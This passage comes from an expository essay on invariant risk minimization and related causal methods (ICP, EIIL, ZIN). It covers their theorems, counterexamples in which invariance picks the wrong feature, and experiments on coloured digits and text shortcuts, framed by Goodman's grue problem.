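ICP fails here too, for a different reason. It assumes that the noise in *Y* has the same distribution in every environment, but the noise is twice as variable in the second environment as in the first. ICP therefore rejects all four sets, including the one that contains only *X*₁. IRM uses the weaker test from the first section, which requires only that the average of *Y* given the feature is the same across environments.

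A rule that ignores both variables and always predicts zero also passes this test, like the useless feature in the first section. Its squared error is 20 in the first environment and 40 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 for *X*₁. IRM excludes it by selecting the invariant rule that predicts best. ICP, by contrast, makes no causal claim if the empty set of variables passes.

### From IRM to IRMv1

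For IRM, a model consists of two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier *w* turns the features into a prediction. (The word "classifier" also covers rules that predict a number.) Write *Rᵉ* for the model's average error, or risk, in environment *e*. The IRM problem is to choose Φ and *w* so as to

minimise Σₑ *Rᵉ*(*w* ∘ Φ)

subject to the condition that, in every training environment *e*, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower risk than *w*. The first line asks for good predictions. The condition asks for features that everyone should use in the same way, so that a researcher who had data from only one environment would choose the same *w* as a researcher who had data from any other. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, this is equivalent to requiring that E[*Y* | Φ] be the same in all the environments,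 for feature values that occur in all of them.

This problem is hard to solve, because checking whether one representation meets the condition means finding the best classifier for it in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with an approximation called IRMv1. They fix the classifier at the number 1, so that Φ itself outputs the prediction, and choose Φ to

minimise Σₑ [ *Rᵉ*(Φ) + *λ* × (slope of *Rᵉ*(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

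The slope shows whether a slight rescaling would improve the predictions. If multiplying every prediction in one environment by 1.01 reduces the error, the predictions there were too small in magnitude. If multiplying by 0.99 reduces it, they were too large. When neither change helps, the slope is zero and the best multiplier is 1. IRMv1 penalises a model for any environment in which the slope is not zero, and the researcher sets the penalty's weight relative to prediction error with *λ*.

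In the worked example, the ERM rule has a slope of about +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, because its predictions are slightly too far from zero in one and too close to zero in the other. These slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ERM does not correct them, but the penalty squares each slope, which prevents the cancellation. The only linear rules with zero slope in both environments are the one that uses *X*₁ with a weight of 1 and the one that always predicts zero. The first predicts better, so a large enough *λ* should lead to the cause. However, the ERM rule predicts so much better in training that *λ* has to exceed about 41 before *X*₁ gets the better total score.

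The researcher cannot tell from the training error that 41 is the right order of magnitude. IRMv1 is also weaker than the condition it replaces. A slope of zero shows only that rescaling the predictions would not help, and some other adjustment might. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the error term to exclude most rules that pass this weaker test but fail the original condition, but they left open whether it excludes all of them.

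### The linear theorem

Two environments were enough to find the cause in the example. With more variables, a spurious rule could hold across a few environments by coincidence, so the main theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues is about how many environments are enough and how different they must be.

The theorem assumes that *Y* depends on some stable features *Z*₁ through the same linear equation in every environment, *Y* = *γ* · *Z*₁ + *ε*, where the noise *ε* has mean zero and is independent of *Z*₁. Other features, *Z*₂, may be related to *Z*₁ and to the noise in any way, and the relation may change between environments. The researcher observes only *d* measurements, each a weighted sum of the features in *Z*₁ and *Z*₂, and it must be possible to recover *Z*₁ by taking weighted sums of these measurements. The theorem doesn't require Gaussian data or environments produced by a particular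 kind of intervention, so in these respects it is more general than ICP's result about finding all the causes.

A linear representation of rank *r* keeps *r* independent combinations of the *d* measurements and discards the rest. The theorem says that if such a representation meets the IRM condition in the training environments, it also meets it in all other environments that share the equation for *Y*, provided that the training environments are in "linear general position". This requires more than

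*d* − *r* + *d*/*r*

environments. (The theorem itself says "at least", but the definition on which it relies says "more than".) It also requires that they differ in enough ways. Take any linear rule other than the true one, and record for each environment how the rule's errors correlate with each of the *d* measurements. This gives one list of *d* numbers per environment. General position demands that, for every wrong rule, these lists span more than *d* − *r* dimensions.

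The proof compares the dimensions of two spaces. A rule meets the IRM condition when its errors are uncorrelated with everything the representation keeps, since otherwise a classifier could use the correlation to do better. If a wrong rule met the condition in every training environment, all its lists would lie within the *d* − *r* dimensions that the representation discards. Under the general position assumption, the lists span more than *d* − *r* dimensions, so no wrong rule can meet the condition in every training environment.

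The required number of environments grows quickly with the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, a researcher needs more than 199 environments for a representation of rank 1, more than 100 at rank 10, and more than 52 at rank 50. A small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 measurements, so at rank 1 she needs more than 1,567 environments. Few researchers have data from that many. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, and in a simulation with twenty measurements they recovered the causal weights quite accurately from three environments. Two environments were enough in the two-variable example, although the theorem requires more than three.

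They also prove that environments chosen without special structure will almost always be in general position once there are enough of them. This doesn't reassure me much, because real environments tend to have structure.

If a thousand hospitals differed in only one respect, which affected their data as *σ*² does in the example, the lists for any wrong rule would span at most two dimensions. With 100 measurements and a representation of rank 10, the theorem requires more than 90 dimensions, so adding more hospitals of the same kind would never meet this requirement.

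Arjovsky and colleagues also limit "all other environments" to those where the average of *Y* given its direct causes is the same as elsewhere. Across these environments, they say, a rule is invariant if and only if it has the lowest possible worst-case error, and if and only if it predicts from the direct causes of *Y* alone. The theorem does not cover a hospital where the disease itself works differently.

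### Beyond linear equations

Arjovsky and colleagues had no such theorem for neural networks, which are not linear. They tried to define a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it almost always holds, but report that they could do neither.

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, later proved without assuming linear equations that any exact solution of the IRM problem has the lowest possible worst-case error across all environments in which *Y* has the same distribution given certain stable features. They use a stricter definition of invariance, which covers the whole distribution of *Y* and not only its average. Their four conditions include that the training environments together cover every value the stable features can take, that the representation has more dimensions than there are stable features, and that the density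 of *Y* varies continuously with the stable features.

The remaining condition is that every representation that is invariant in the training environments is also invariant in all the others. In the linear theorem this followed from general position, but here it is assumed. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that it does not generally hold, and that nobody had yet found conditions on the training data that ensure it in their setting. For someone who hoped that invariance would answer Goodman, this assumption matters most, because people who project "grue" and people who project "green" can both accept the theorem and still disagree about whether the condition is true.

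The version for classification replaces continuity with a requirement that the stable features never fully determine the label. This excludes the cows and camels example if an animal's shape always determines its label. The theorem might still hold in such cases, but the proof doesn't cover them. The proof also doesn't cover IRMv1, because Toyota and Fukumizu assume an exact solution to the original problem. They mention that Kamath and colleagues had already constructed data for which even an exact solution fails to minimise the worst-case error.

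### When the causal variables are hidden

ICP takes a list of variables as given, and the linear theorem allows for variables that have been mixed by weighted sums. A photograph mixes the animal's shape, its pose, the background and the light in a far more complicated way. Causal representation learning is research on recovering such variables from raw data. Its theorems concern identifiability, or whether the data could determine the hidden variables even in principle.

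Yao, Rancati and colleagues showed in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) that 30 earlier identifiability results are special cases of one theorem. The theorem assumes that a smooth, reversible process turns the hidden variables into the data, and that some block of these variables shares a property across two or more sets of observations. The property need not concern a target. For example, if two photographs show the same animal in the same pose against different backgrounds, the shape and pose have exactly the same values in both. In other applications, a block has the same distribution in two environments, or the same relation to a target, as in IRM.

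A researcher then trains an encoder, a function from photographs to numbers, under two constraints. The selected numbers must have the shared property, and they must preserve all the information in the block. Like the requirement of predictive power in IRM, the second constraint rules out trivial solutions, such as an encoder that always outputs zero, which would satisfy the first constraint. According to the theorem, the selected numbers will contain all the information about the shape and pose and no information about anything else, except what the shape and pose themselves reveal.

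This is called block-identifiability, and it does not separate the variables within a block. One number might be the sum of shape and pose, and another their difference. To isolate the shape, the researcher would need further observations in which the pose changes but the shape stays the same.

The background varies, so it lies outside the invariant block, and Yao and colleagues prove that in general the data do not determine such variables. Many encoders satisfy the constraints equally well but represent the background differently, and some mix it with the shape. If the varying variables are independent of the invariant ones and the encoder keeps all the information in the photograph, then what remains after removing the invariant block does describe the varying variables. But the two are not independent in the photographs that caused the original problem, where cows usually stand on grass.

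The theorem's version of general position is the assumption that any quantity that depends even slightly on a variable outside the block lacks the shared property. If the light happened to be the same in every pair of photographs, the data would not distinguish it from the shape and pose, and the researcher would recover a block containing all three. She also has to know which observations share a property and, in the basic version, how many variables are in the block.

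Even a perfectly identified variable may be a poor predictor. An encoder trained to find variables with matching distributions could recover background colour from the data of the two countries in the first section, although the relation between background colour and the animal's name differed between those countries. A theorem about which variables the data determine does not establish which of them have a stable relation to the target.

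It also does not show that the environments came from real interventions. Yao and colleagues showed this with simulated data in which one hidden variable causes a second, which causes a third. They replaced the second variable with unrelated random values, while the third still depended on the original values. This change makes no causal sense, and they call it a "nintervention". The distributions of the first and third variables stayed the same. An encoder trained to find matching distributions recovered those two well, with *R*² scores of 0.86 and 0.87 (1 is perfect), but scored only 0.07 on the second. Researchers often need explicit causal assumptions, in addition to invariance, to find out which recovered variables cause which.

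Yao and colleagues also tried a related method on video recordings of ants, to detect when the ants groomed one another and then estimate how exposure to a chemical affected their grooming. The method penalises a model whose error differs between recordings. In one of the two ways they sampled the data, a moderate penalty reduced the average bias in the estimated effect from 100 per cent of the true effect to 20 per cent. A much heavier penalty made the model worse at recognising grooming. The theorem does not specify how strong the penalty should be, and they chose its strength by checking the results on a small set of labelled recordings.

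The theorem fits text less well. Yao and colleagues assume continuous variables, but sentences consist of discrete words, and many different sentences can express the same thought. The theorem also gives no guarantees for a limited amount of data. A researcher looking for hidden moral variables in text can use the method, but she would need a different theorem to show that she had found them.

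## Counterexamples: when invariance picks out the wrong feature

The theorems about invariance all assume that the training environments differ in suitable ways. A short proof shows why every method that compares environments needs such an assumption.

### Features that agree on the training data

Suppose two features, *f* and *g*, have the same value on every training example. The error rate, IRM penalty and ICP test for *f* depend only on each example's value of *f*, target and environment. Replacing *f* with *g* changes none of these, so the results are the same. If *f* passes a test of invariance, *g* passes by the same margin, even if the two features lead to opposite predictions on every input outside the training set.

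She could still prefer *f* because its formula is shorter, but then she is relying on simplicity, and Goodman's objection to simplicity applies. Unlabelled images from a new hospital might show her that *f* and *g* disagree there, but not which is right.

Comparing environments can therefore expose a gerrymandered feature only if the feature depends on something that varied among the training environments. Suppose the gemmologist uses the colours in her notebook to predict which stones contain chromium, and groups the stones by mine, country or decade. She examined all of them before *t*, so "green" and "grue" apply to the same stones in every group, and "grue" passes the test whenever "green" does. If *t* had instead been the start of 2020, and her records ran to 2025, the relation between being grue and containing chromium would reverse at *t*, and the test would reject "grue". But it can't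 reject any version of "grue" whose *t* is still in the future.

Variation in a feature within each environment doesn't help if the feature's link to the label is equally strong in every environment, as it was for background colour in the two countries. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, similarly prove that, for a linear model with Gaussian data, no amount of data determines which features are invariant if the spurious features have the same relation to the target in every training environment. In one of their simulations, the method went from finding 20 per cent of the invariant features to finding all of them as the differences between environments increased.

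### Too few environments

The test can miss a spurious relation even when it varies between environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studied a model with a label of +1 or −1 and unlimited data from each environment. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies. The researcher observes a mixture of all the features.

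A small example shows what can go wrong. Two hospitals label X-rays +1 for pneumonia and −1 for healthy lungs, and each has equal numbers of both. Two artefacts, the position of the metal token and the brightness of the film, are related to the label. Each varies around its average with a variance of 1. These are the averages for patients with pneumonia, and for healthy patients they have the opposite sign:

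| | Token position | Brightness | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Hospital B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Neither artefact is invariant on its own, but their sum is. A rule that diagnoses pneumonia whenever the sum is positive is wrong about 8 per cent of the time in both hospitals. Suppose that a genuine sign of disease in the lungs averages +1 in patients with pneumonia and −1 in those without, also with a variance of 1. A rule based on this sign is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. IRM chooses the best predictor among the invariant ones, so it chooses the sum of the artefacts over the sign of disease. In a third hospital, where both artefacts have the opposite relation to the label and average −1.5 and −0.5 in patients with pneumonia, the rule based on the sum is wrong 92 per cent of the time.

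If the researcher had also trained on a third hospital, where the two artefacts averaged 1 and 0.5, she would have found that their sum was 1.5 there instead of 2. No other weighted sum of the artefacts is stable across all three hospitals. Similarly, in a simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two sets of features were invariant across two environments, but only one remained invariant when a third environment was added.

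Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version for linear mixtures. If there are more environments than environmental features, then under mild conditions any useful linear representation that meets the IRM condition uses only the invariant features. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some representation that meets the condition uses environmental features and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor. If the environmental features are informative enough, a predictor can use them alone and still have the lower error. Arjovsky and colleagues had given a sufficient number of environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues also show what happens with too few, such as 100 environments for 100 environmental features.

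Dividing the same data more finely doesn't solve this problem. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) considers the extreme case in which every environment contains a single example. In that case REx, a related method that penalises differences in error between environments, has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify the invariant feature.

Finding the invariant feature may take too much computation, even with enough data from enough environments. Zhou and colleagues describe cases in which an exhaustive search would find it from a moderate amount of data. If a related problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm could do the same.

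### A predictor that changes outside the training data

The guarantee for large numbers of environments requires a linear mixture. For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant during training. They draw a ball around the typical values of the environmental features in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all its data. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features, as ERM would, outside them. With 100 environmental features, one choice of radius leaves at most about four training inputs in a million outside the balls.

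Only the few training inputs outside the balls contribute to the IRMv1 penalty, so the penalty is tiny. In a new environment far from the training ones, almost every input lies outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like the ERM predictor. If the environmental features there correlate strongly enough with the label in the opposite direction, almost all its predictions are wrong.

Like "grue", which matches "green" only for things examined before *t*, this predictor matches the invariant one only near the training data. If no training input lies outside the balls, the two predictors agree on every training example, and no test that uses only the training data can distinguish them. If a few inputs do lie outside, the situation may be worse than with emeralds. The gemmologist's observations support "grue" no better than "green", but the contrived predictor may do better than the invariant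 one on the training objective, because it uses ERM's rule on those inputs and that rule has a lower average error there. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect this to happen often when there are many environmental features.

The theorem shows that the predictor exists, but not that a network would learn it. Training procedures may well avoid such an odd rule, but the protection would then come from the training procedure and not from the invariance test. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so a representation can in effect memorise each one.

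Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM is reliable in this setting only if the training environments approximately cover all the environments that might occur, and that ERM should then do just as well. Kamath and colleagues show that less coverage can be enough if the environments vary in a regular way. Suppose a single number *θ* between 0 and 1, such as the share of cows on grass, determines an environment's distribution. If the distribution changes only continuously with *θ*, a feature can be invariant in every environment with *θ* below ¼ and still fail in others, so even infinitely many training environments can be too few. But if the distribution is an analytic function of *θ*, its values over any short interval determine its values everywhere. With finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments are then enough to identify every feature that meets the full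 IRM condition.

Analyticity is a natural assumption for many physical quantities, but it rules out the grue hypothesis from the start. If emeralds were green up to *t* and blue afterwards, their colour would not be an analytic function of time. A researcher who has seen only environments with *θ* below ¼ can't confirm from her data that the function is still analytic above ¼.

### An approximation that accepts too much

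IRMv1 can choose badly even when the training environments are sufficient. Kamath and colleagues show this with an example based on a test by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which a network classifies handwritten digits coloured red or green. They reduce each picture to two bits, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour, and each bit indicates a label. The true label *Y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An environment is a pair of flip rates, which are the probabilities that the shape and the colour indicate the wrong label.

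The training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), so the shape is invariant and the colour isn't. In the test environment, (0.1, 0.9), the colour is nearly always wrong. Kamath and colleagues compare ERM with two versions of IRM. One imposes the full condition. The other is the linear form, which requires only that the slope in the IRMv1 penalty be exactly zero in every training environment, and which IRMv1 approaches as *λ* increases. The predictions below are the values each rule gives if the shape indicates +1, and the loss is half the average squared error:

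| Rule | Prediction if colour agrees | Prediction if colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

(The predictions listed for ERM actually give a test loss of 0.30, which doesn't change the order.) All three rules choose the label that the shape indicates, but with different confidence. The linear form of IRM depends on colour more than ERM does, even though IRM is meant to remove that dependence. A larger *λ* makes the dependence stronger.

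The linear form makes this mistake because it tests only whether rescaling would help. Among pictures whose shape indicates +1, those whose colour agrees have an average *Y* of 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second. The linear form predicts 0.956, slightly too high in both. Those whose colour disagrees have averages of 0.385 and 0.5, and the prediction of 0.294 is too low in both. Scaling every prediction down would improve the first group and worsen the second, and in each environment these effects cancel exactly. The full IRM condition rejects the rule because it compares the averages for each prediction separately, and 0.385 differs from 0.5.

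More environments of this kind would not remove the rule. Write *a* for the prediction when shape and colour agree and *b* for the prediction when they disagree. If the slope is zero at two different colour flip rates, either *a* = *b* or *a* + *b* = 1.25. Solving for both cases gives four rules that treat the two labels symmetrically:

- always predict 0;
- *a* = *b* = 0.8, the full IRM rule;
- *a* = 0.956 and *b* = 0.294, the linear form's choice;
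- *a* = 0.294 and *b* = 0.956.

Each of these rules has zero slope at every colour flip rate. The third has the lowest training error when the colour is usually right, so the linear form selects it no matter how many such environments the researcher adds. The third and fourth rules exist only if the shape's flip rate is below about 0.146. The original example used a rate of 0.25, which is above this threshold, and the linear form worked.

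When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with the problematic flip rates, IRMv1 performed about as well as ERM, although the calculation for an ideal learner had predicted it would do worse. Even so, IRMv1 lost the clear advantage it had on the original example. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, found that the result can also depend on the scale of the true weights. In their linear tests, IRMv1 did better than ERM when these weights were close to 1 and worse when they were much smaller.

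With finite data, sampling error makes it likely that no useful feature meets the full IRM condition exactly. Two features can also both meet the condition, and IRM can then select the one that does worse in new environments. Kamath and colleagues construct two features, each with the same relation to the target in every environment. The second is often zero, which gives no information, and how often it is zero depends on the environment. If it is zero less often in the training environments than in later ones, IRM selects it, although the first feature has the lower worst-case error. Requiring a feature's own distribution to be the same in every environment would prevent this mistake, but it would also exclude good features such as animal shape.

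### Re-sorting the same examples

So far, the environments have been given. The verdict can change completely if someone groups the same examples differently.

We start with 10,000 coloured digits from each of two sources. Shape indicates the wrong label for 25 per cent of the digits in both sources, while colour does so for 10 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other, so only shape is invariant. We then pool the 20,000 examples and sort them into two new groups without regard to colour. Group A gets 70 per cent of the examples whose shape indicates the wrong label and about 43 per cent of the others. The rest go into group B.

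| What indicates the right label | Source 1 | Source 2 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 6,750 | 6,000 | 5,525 | 7,225 |
| Shape only | 750 | 1,500 | 975 | 1,275 |
| Colour only | 2,250 | 2,000 | 2,975 | 1,275 |
| Neither | 250 | 500 | 525 | 225 |
| **Shape's flip rate** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| **Colour's flip rate** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

No example has changed, so every row of counts has the same total as before. But colour is now invariant and shape is not. IRM would select shape from the original sources and colour from the new groups. ICP would identify no cause in either case, because half the labels in every group are +1, so the empty set passes its invariance test.

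A defender of the invariance test can reasonably reply that the new groups are no more legitimate than the specialist hospital in the lung disease example. Examples are sorted by whether their shape matches their label, so the target affects which group each example is in, and ICP's guarantee excludes environments of that kind.

The reply works if we know how the groups arose. Suppose instead that a researcher receives groups A and B as data from two countries. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes two causal processes that would produce the same pooled data. In the first, shape determines the label with 25 per cent noise, and the label then influences colour by an amount that depends on the environment. In the second, colour determines the label with 15 per cent noise, and the label influences shape.

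A version of the second process would produce groups A and B without anyone looking at a label, which would make them legitimate environments. Someone who wanted groups like the original sources would then have to sort the examples by whether their *colour* matched the label. Each grouping looks natural under one causal process and contrived under the other, much as "green" and "grue" each look contrived to someone who starts with the other vocabulary.

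### Can ICP's condition be checked?

Some checks need only data. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) constructed its own environments and measured how much information the inputs carried about an example's environment. It required at least 0.05 nats (a unit of information), because an invariance penalty would otherwise have nothing to act on. It also checked whether the inputs could account for the association between environment and target.

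These checks can reveal that a set of environments is useless, but they can't show whether the target influenced the grouping. In each source and each new group in the table above, half the labels are +1, and shape and colour each indicate +1 for half the examples. The environment therefore carries no information about the target, the shape or the colour taken separately, so measures of this kind give zero for both groupings.

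ICP sometimes gives a warning by rejecting every set of variables, but it gives none for groups A and B because colour passes easily.

The researcher therefore needs some causal knowledge, although she doesn't need to know which features cause the target. She may know, for example, that each photograph's country was fixed before anyone labelled the photograph. She must also have reason to believe that nobody used the labels to choose which photographs to keep, and that the country doesn't change how the label depends on its causes. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) compares environments to the control and treatment groups of a natural experiment, and it assumes that the causal mechanisms are the same in all of them. The justification for that assumption has to come from knowledge of how the groups were formed.

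### Learning the environments from data

Researchers often have no record of where their examples came from. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) proposed EIIL, a method meant to recover useful environments from the pooled data. It trains an ordinary model with ERM and searches for the split of the examples into two groups across which that model's features are least invariant. It then runs IRM or a similar method on those groups.

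On coloured digits, ERM learns to use colour because it predicts the label correctly more often than shape does in the pooled data. EIIL looks for the split that makes colour least invariant, which puts the 85 per cent of examples where colour predicts the label correctly in one group and the other 15 per cent in another. Shape is wrong a quarter of the time in both groups, so IRM trained on them selects shape. On test data where colour was usually wrong, EIIL reached 68.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 13.8 per cent for ERM and 65.5 per cent for IRM with the original environments. A classifier that used shape perfectly could reach only 75 per cent.

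This success is surprising, because EIIL uses the target to sort the examples. It worked here because ERM had learned the wrong feature and shape's errors in predicting the label were independent of colour's. If ERM had learned shape, EIIL would have divided the examples by whether shape predicted the label correctly, and colour would have looked invariant. Creager and colleagues confirmed this by varying how often the label disagreed with the shape. EIIL generalised better than IRM when this rate was above 20 per cent. It failed when the rate was below 10 per cent, because ERM then learned shape.

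Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on a second set of coloured digits, built from the process in which colour is the invariant feature. Its pooled training data had the same distribution of shape, colour and label as the original. These are the test accuracies:

| Method | Knows the environments? | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
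| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Both times, ERM relied mainly on colour and EIIL on shape, so each did badly on one of the sets. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did reasonably well on both. Lin and colleagues prove that, for data from processes of this kind, whenever the spurious features are related to the target in the pooled distribution, another process with different invariant features would produce the same distribution. So no method can identify the invariant features from inputs and targets alone without a further assumption.

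EIIL relies on the assumption that ordinary training finds the spurious feature first. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) warns that EIIL can perform much worse unless its first model is strongly biased. The assumption is often reasonable for photographs. Creager and colleagues used pictures of land birds and water birds, most pasted onto a matching background. EIIL put most of the birds with mismatched backgrounds into one group, and accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy rose from 60.3 to 78.7 per cent. But researchers need a reason to think a model has learned a shortcut before they treat its mistakes as evidence of one.

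Lin and colleagues prefer to use additional information about each example, such as the time or place of recording. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the data by this information in the way that best exposes unstable features. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, ZIN finds the invariant features if two conditions hold. First, every division it could make must leave the relation between the invariant features and the target unchanged. Second, for each spurious feature, some division must reveal a change in that feature's relation to the target. They also prove that the method fails if either condition is false. Dividing the data by the target, or assigning each example to a group individually as EIIL does, violates the first condition.

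Lin and colleagues trained models to predict the prices of houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested them on newer houses. ZIN used the year of construction to form environments, and its average squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM. They also trained models to identify the type of land cover from satellite data, leaving Africa out of training. Accuracy in Africa was 66.1 per cent when ZIN formed environments from location, 62.5 per cent when it used climate, and 58.3 per cent for ERM. They attribute the weaker result for climate to the information it contains about land cover, which violates the first condition. To choose between location and climate in advance, a researcher has to know something about what causes land cover.

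Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, try to do without the additional information. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a method can learn to form environments from input attributes that are independent of the target. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the conditions supply the missing assumption. The two-bit example has no such attribute, since shape and colour are both related to the label.

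## Experiments: planted shortcuts and natural differences between data sources

The theorems and counterexamples do not show how often real data are suitable for an invariance test. Some researchers have investigated this by planting a spurious feature in their data, so that they know what a good method should ignore. Others have used data from sources that already differed, where nobody knows beforehand which features are spurious. Methods that look for invariance have usually done well with planted features, but they have rarely done better than ordinary training on data from naturally different sources.

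### Coloured digits

The best-known planted feature is the colour in Colored MNIST, the test on which Kamath and colleagues based their two-bit example. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They labelled the images correctly, then flipped each label with a probability of 25 per cent. They coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, but used the wrong colour for 10 per cent of the images in one training environment, 20 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test environment.

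Perfect reading of the digits therefore gives an accuracy of 75 per cent, while colour alone gives 85 per cent in training and 10 per cent in the test. These are the accuracies of the trained networks:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network trained on grey images shows that ERM can learn to read the digits. ERM relied on colour in the coloured images only because Arjovsky and colleagues had flipped so many labels. Creager and colleagues found that it learns shape when the flip rate is low.

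IRM was about six percentage points less accurate than the network that received no colour information. It still depended on colour mainly in its most confident predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few of these predictions to reveal the small differences between environments.

They also point out that a rival method could have done equally well by looking for features whose distribution among images with the same label stays the same across environments. Digit shape meets this condition because the mix of digits is the same in all three environments. So the result supports the general idea of comparing environments more than it supports IRM's particular definition of invariance.

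IRM's success also depends on *λ*, the weight of its penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, repeated the test, holding out each of the three environments in turn and trying 20 random combinations of settings for each method. When they chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on spare images from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8 per cent and ERM 52.0. When they chose by accuracy on images from the test environment, IRM averaged 70.2 per cent and ERM 58.5.

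The table shows why. A researcher who compared the two networks by training accuracy would prefer the one that uses colour, so she would choose a *λ* too small to have much effect. To choose a better value, she needs examples from the environment in which colour is misleading, or some other reason to distrust colour, and in practice she may have neither.

### Shortcuts planted in text

Colour in Colored MNIST depends directly on the label, but a spurious correlation can arise in other ways. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them, using 100,000 book reviews (helpful or unhelpful), 127,600 news articles (four topics) and 87,533 film plots (thriller or romance).

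- **The label produces the shortcut.** They inserted a neutral word throughout each text, such as "moon" or "sun" in the book reviews. The word matched the label 70 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other.
- **A hidden variable affects both.** This variable influenced the label and also determined the inserted word, with an error rate of 1 per cent in one environment and 10 per cent in the other.
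- **Selection creates the correlation.** They inserted nothing, but chose which texts to include. Long romances and short thrillers, for example, made up 70 per cent of the film plots in one environment and 90 per cent in the other.

In the test data they reversed the shortcut completely, so that all the romances were short and all the thrillers were long. These are the test accuracies, with ERM first and IRM second:

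| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new texts with the shortcut intact, it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it had discarded a feature that was still useful there.

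Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between the two training environments. When it was equally strong in both, IRM had no advantage over ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to stop using the shortcut, and its accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

The evidence that IRM helps with hidden variables is weaker than it appears from the table. In an appendix with results for several values of *λ*, ERM was more accurate than IRM in every comparison involving a hidden variable, although the accompanying text says that IRM consistently did better. It is not clear why these results differ from the main ones. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose *λ* based on accuracy on out-of-distribution data, which would not be available in practice. This probably mattered little for the other two kinds of shortcut, since IRM beat ERM at nearly every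 value they tried.

In the selection experiment, whether a plot was included depended partly on its genre, which may seem to conflict with the rule that the target must not influence which environment an example belongs to. IRM still worked because Grunenwald and colleagues selected plots by whether their *length* matched the genre, which made length the unstable feature. If they had selected by whether the vocabulary matched the genre, vocabulary would have become unstable instead, as shape did when we re-sorted the coloured digits. IRM found the feature they had chosen to keep stable, but the experiment could not show whether that choice was right.

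They also kept the proportions of the labels the same in every environment, which matters when the label is a cause of the text. Suppose a word appears in 40 per cent of thrillers and 10 per cent of romances in every environment. In an environment where half of the plots are thrillers, a plot with this word has an 80 per cent chance of being a thriller. In one where four-fifths are thrillers, the chance is 94 per cent. Writers use the word the same way in both environments, but it fails the invariance test because the mix of genres differs. Natural data sources often differ in their label proportions, so results from balanced data may not apply to them.

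### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues then tried less artificial shortcuts. One was the association between gender and profession in about 400,000 short biographies. A model had to tell two professions apart, such as physicians and nurses. In one training environment, 99 per cent of the biographies were of people with the more common gender for their profession, and in the other, 80 per cent were. All the test biographies were of people with the less common gender. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43 per cent for ERM and 79 per cent for IRM. IRM did better for every pair, although its accuracy for attorneys and paralegals was only 47 per cent.

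The words in a biography usually reveal the profession clearly, so Grunenwald and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender a competitive predictor. In a single additional run with six professions, ERM reached 71 per cent accuracy on the reversed data and followed the misleading gender cue in only about a quarter of its predictions. Finding a shortcut in the data is therefore not enough to show that ordinary training will rely on it.

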